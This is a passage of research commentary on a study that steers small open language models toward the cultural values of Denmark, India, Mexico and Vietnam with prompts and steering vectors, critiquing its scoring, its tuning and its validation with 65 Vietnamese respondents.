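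In the direct test, the model answers ten survey questions, such as how important God is in its life. The scenario test turns each topic into a choice. For example, a company may replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the policy. Dang and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the answers A and B:

score = probability of one pole / (probability of that pole + probability of the other)

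The study steered three small open models toward Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The basic prompt named only the country. The advanced prompt described a person whose answers to the ten survey questions were close to the national average. Two hybrid methods combined the advanced prompt with a steering vector, which was built without that prompt in Hybrid 1 and with it in Hybrid 2.

The next table gives distances to the human position on the map, measured by the scenario test and averaged over India, Mexico and Vietnam. Lower distances are better.

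| Model | Unsteered | Basic prompt | Advanced prompt | Hybrid 1 | Hybrid 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.54 | 3.42 | 2.25 | 1.34 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.30 | 2.42 | 2.16 | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 3.46 | 3.31 | 2.92 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The basic prompt barely reduces the distance, and in Llama it slightly increases it. The hybrids reduce it much more, especially in Qwen. Denmark is an exception for Gemma. The advanced prompt alone reduces the distance there from 2.14 to 1.19, but Hybrid 1 reduces it only to 1.63 and Hybrid 2 only to 2.09.

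The prompts gave different results on the direct survey. Llama refused 10% of the questions under the basic prompt and 30% under the advanced one, while 40% of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. This is surprising because the advanced prompt practically contains the answers. For example, the Indian profile states that God is very important to the person, and the survey then asks how important God is. A model could do well by copying from the prompt, so the direct survey should have been the easier test.

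Dang and colleagues conclude that scenarios reveal preferences that the survey obscures. But the scenario score counts only responses A and B, so it leaves out refusals. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 1% and B 0.5%, and most of the remaining probability goes to the opening words of a refusal. Its score is 0.01/0.015, or 0.67, which looks like a moderate preference for A. Reporting the combined probability of A and B would show how likely the model was to choose either one.

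The tests also disagree about the unsteered models, which appear more secular and more self-expressive on the scenarios than on the survey. The researchers tuned each vector's strength on other scenarios from the same dataset, which favours the hybrids on the scenario test, much as tuning on PVQ ratings favoured the PVQ in the study by Han and colleagues. Scoring the hybrids on the survey questions would show how much of their lead carries over to the survey.

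A vector for one axis also moved the models along the other. For every unit of intended movement, the vectors alone produced between 0.72 and 0.81 units on the other axis. Dang and colleagues compare this with human data, in which the two axes correlate at 0.47 across countries. If the axes have equal spread, a country one unit higher on one axis would be about 0.47 units higher on the other, so the models' off-target shifts are larger than the human pattern implies. These ratios don't include the direction of each shift, so they can't show whether the models moved in the direction the human correlation predicts.

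Even the intended shift can reverse between sets of scenarios. A vector built to separate self-expression from survival moved Qwen toward self-expression in workplace scenarios (0.15) and toward survival in legal ones (−0.22). Averaged over workplace, legal and family scenarios, the shift was almost exactly zero. In Llama, the same kind of vector moved choices toward survival in all three settings, although it was built to point toward self-expression. The vectors may partly disturb the models' choices rather than steer them, which could be tested by comparing them with random vectors of the same length.

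### A check with 65 Vietnamese respondents

Dang and colleagues tested whether the scenarios measure the same things as the survey by giving both to 65 people in Vietnam. Each person answered the ten survey questions and three matching scenarios per question. The table shows how strongly the survey answer correlated with the number of matching choices.

| Axis | Question | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
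| Traditional or secular | Importance of God | 0.65 |
| Traditional or secular | Respect for authority | 0.58 |
| Traditional or secular | Children's autonomy | 0.41 |
| Traditional or secular | National pride | 0.12 |
| Traditional or secular | Abortion | 0.07 |
| Survival or self-expression | Homosexuality | 0.57 |
| Survival or self-expression | Happiness | 0.20 |
| Survival or self-expression | Signing petitions | 0.13 |
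| Survival or self-expression | Security or self-expression as a national goal | −0.11 |
| Survival or self-expression | Trust in people | −0.30 |

Six of the ten questions are statistically significant on at least one of two tests, which the paper presents as support for the scenarios. One of the six is trust, but its correlation is negative. People who said that most people can be trusted tended to choose the less trusting option, which is evidence against the trust scenarios. Abortion is significant only on the other test, a regression on individual choices.

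The average correlation is 0.37 for the traditional–secular questions but only 0.10 for the survival–self-expression questions. These figures are rough because they come from 65 people and three scenarios per question, and such short scales will have lowered them. Still, the scenarios seem to capture much less of the second axis. Dang and colleagues attribute some of the weak results to differences in content. For example, the happiness scenarios present a conflict between happiness and duty, while survey respondents report how happy they are.

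A person or a persona can be happy and still put duty first. So if a prompt moves a model toward self-expression on the survey but not in the scenarios, this may be because the two tests measure different things. A disagreement between the tests on God or authority would be more informative, because people's answers to those survey questions predict their answers to the scenarios.
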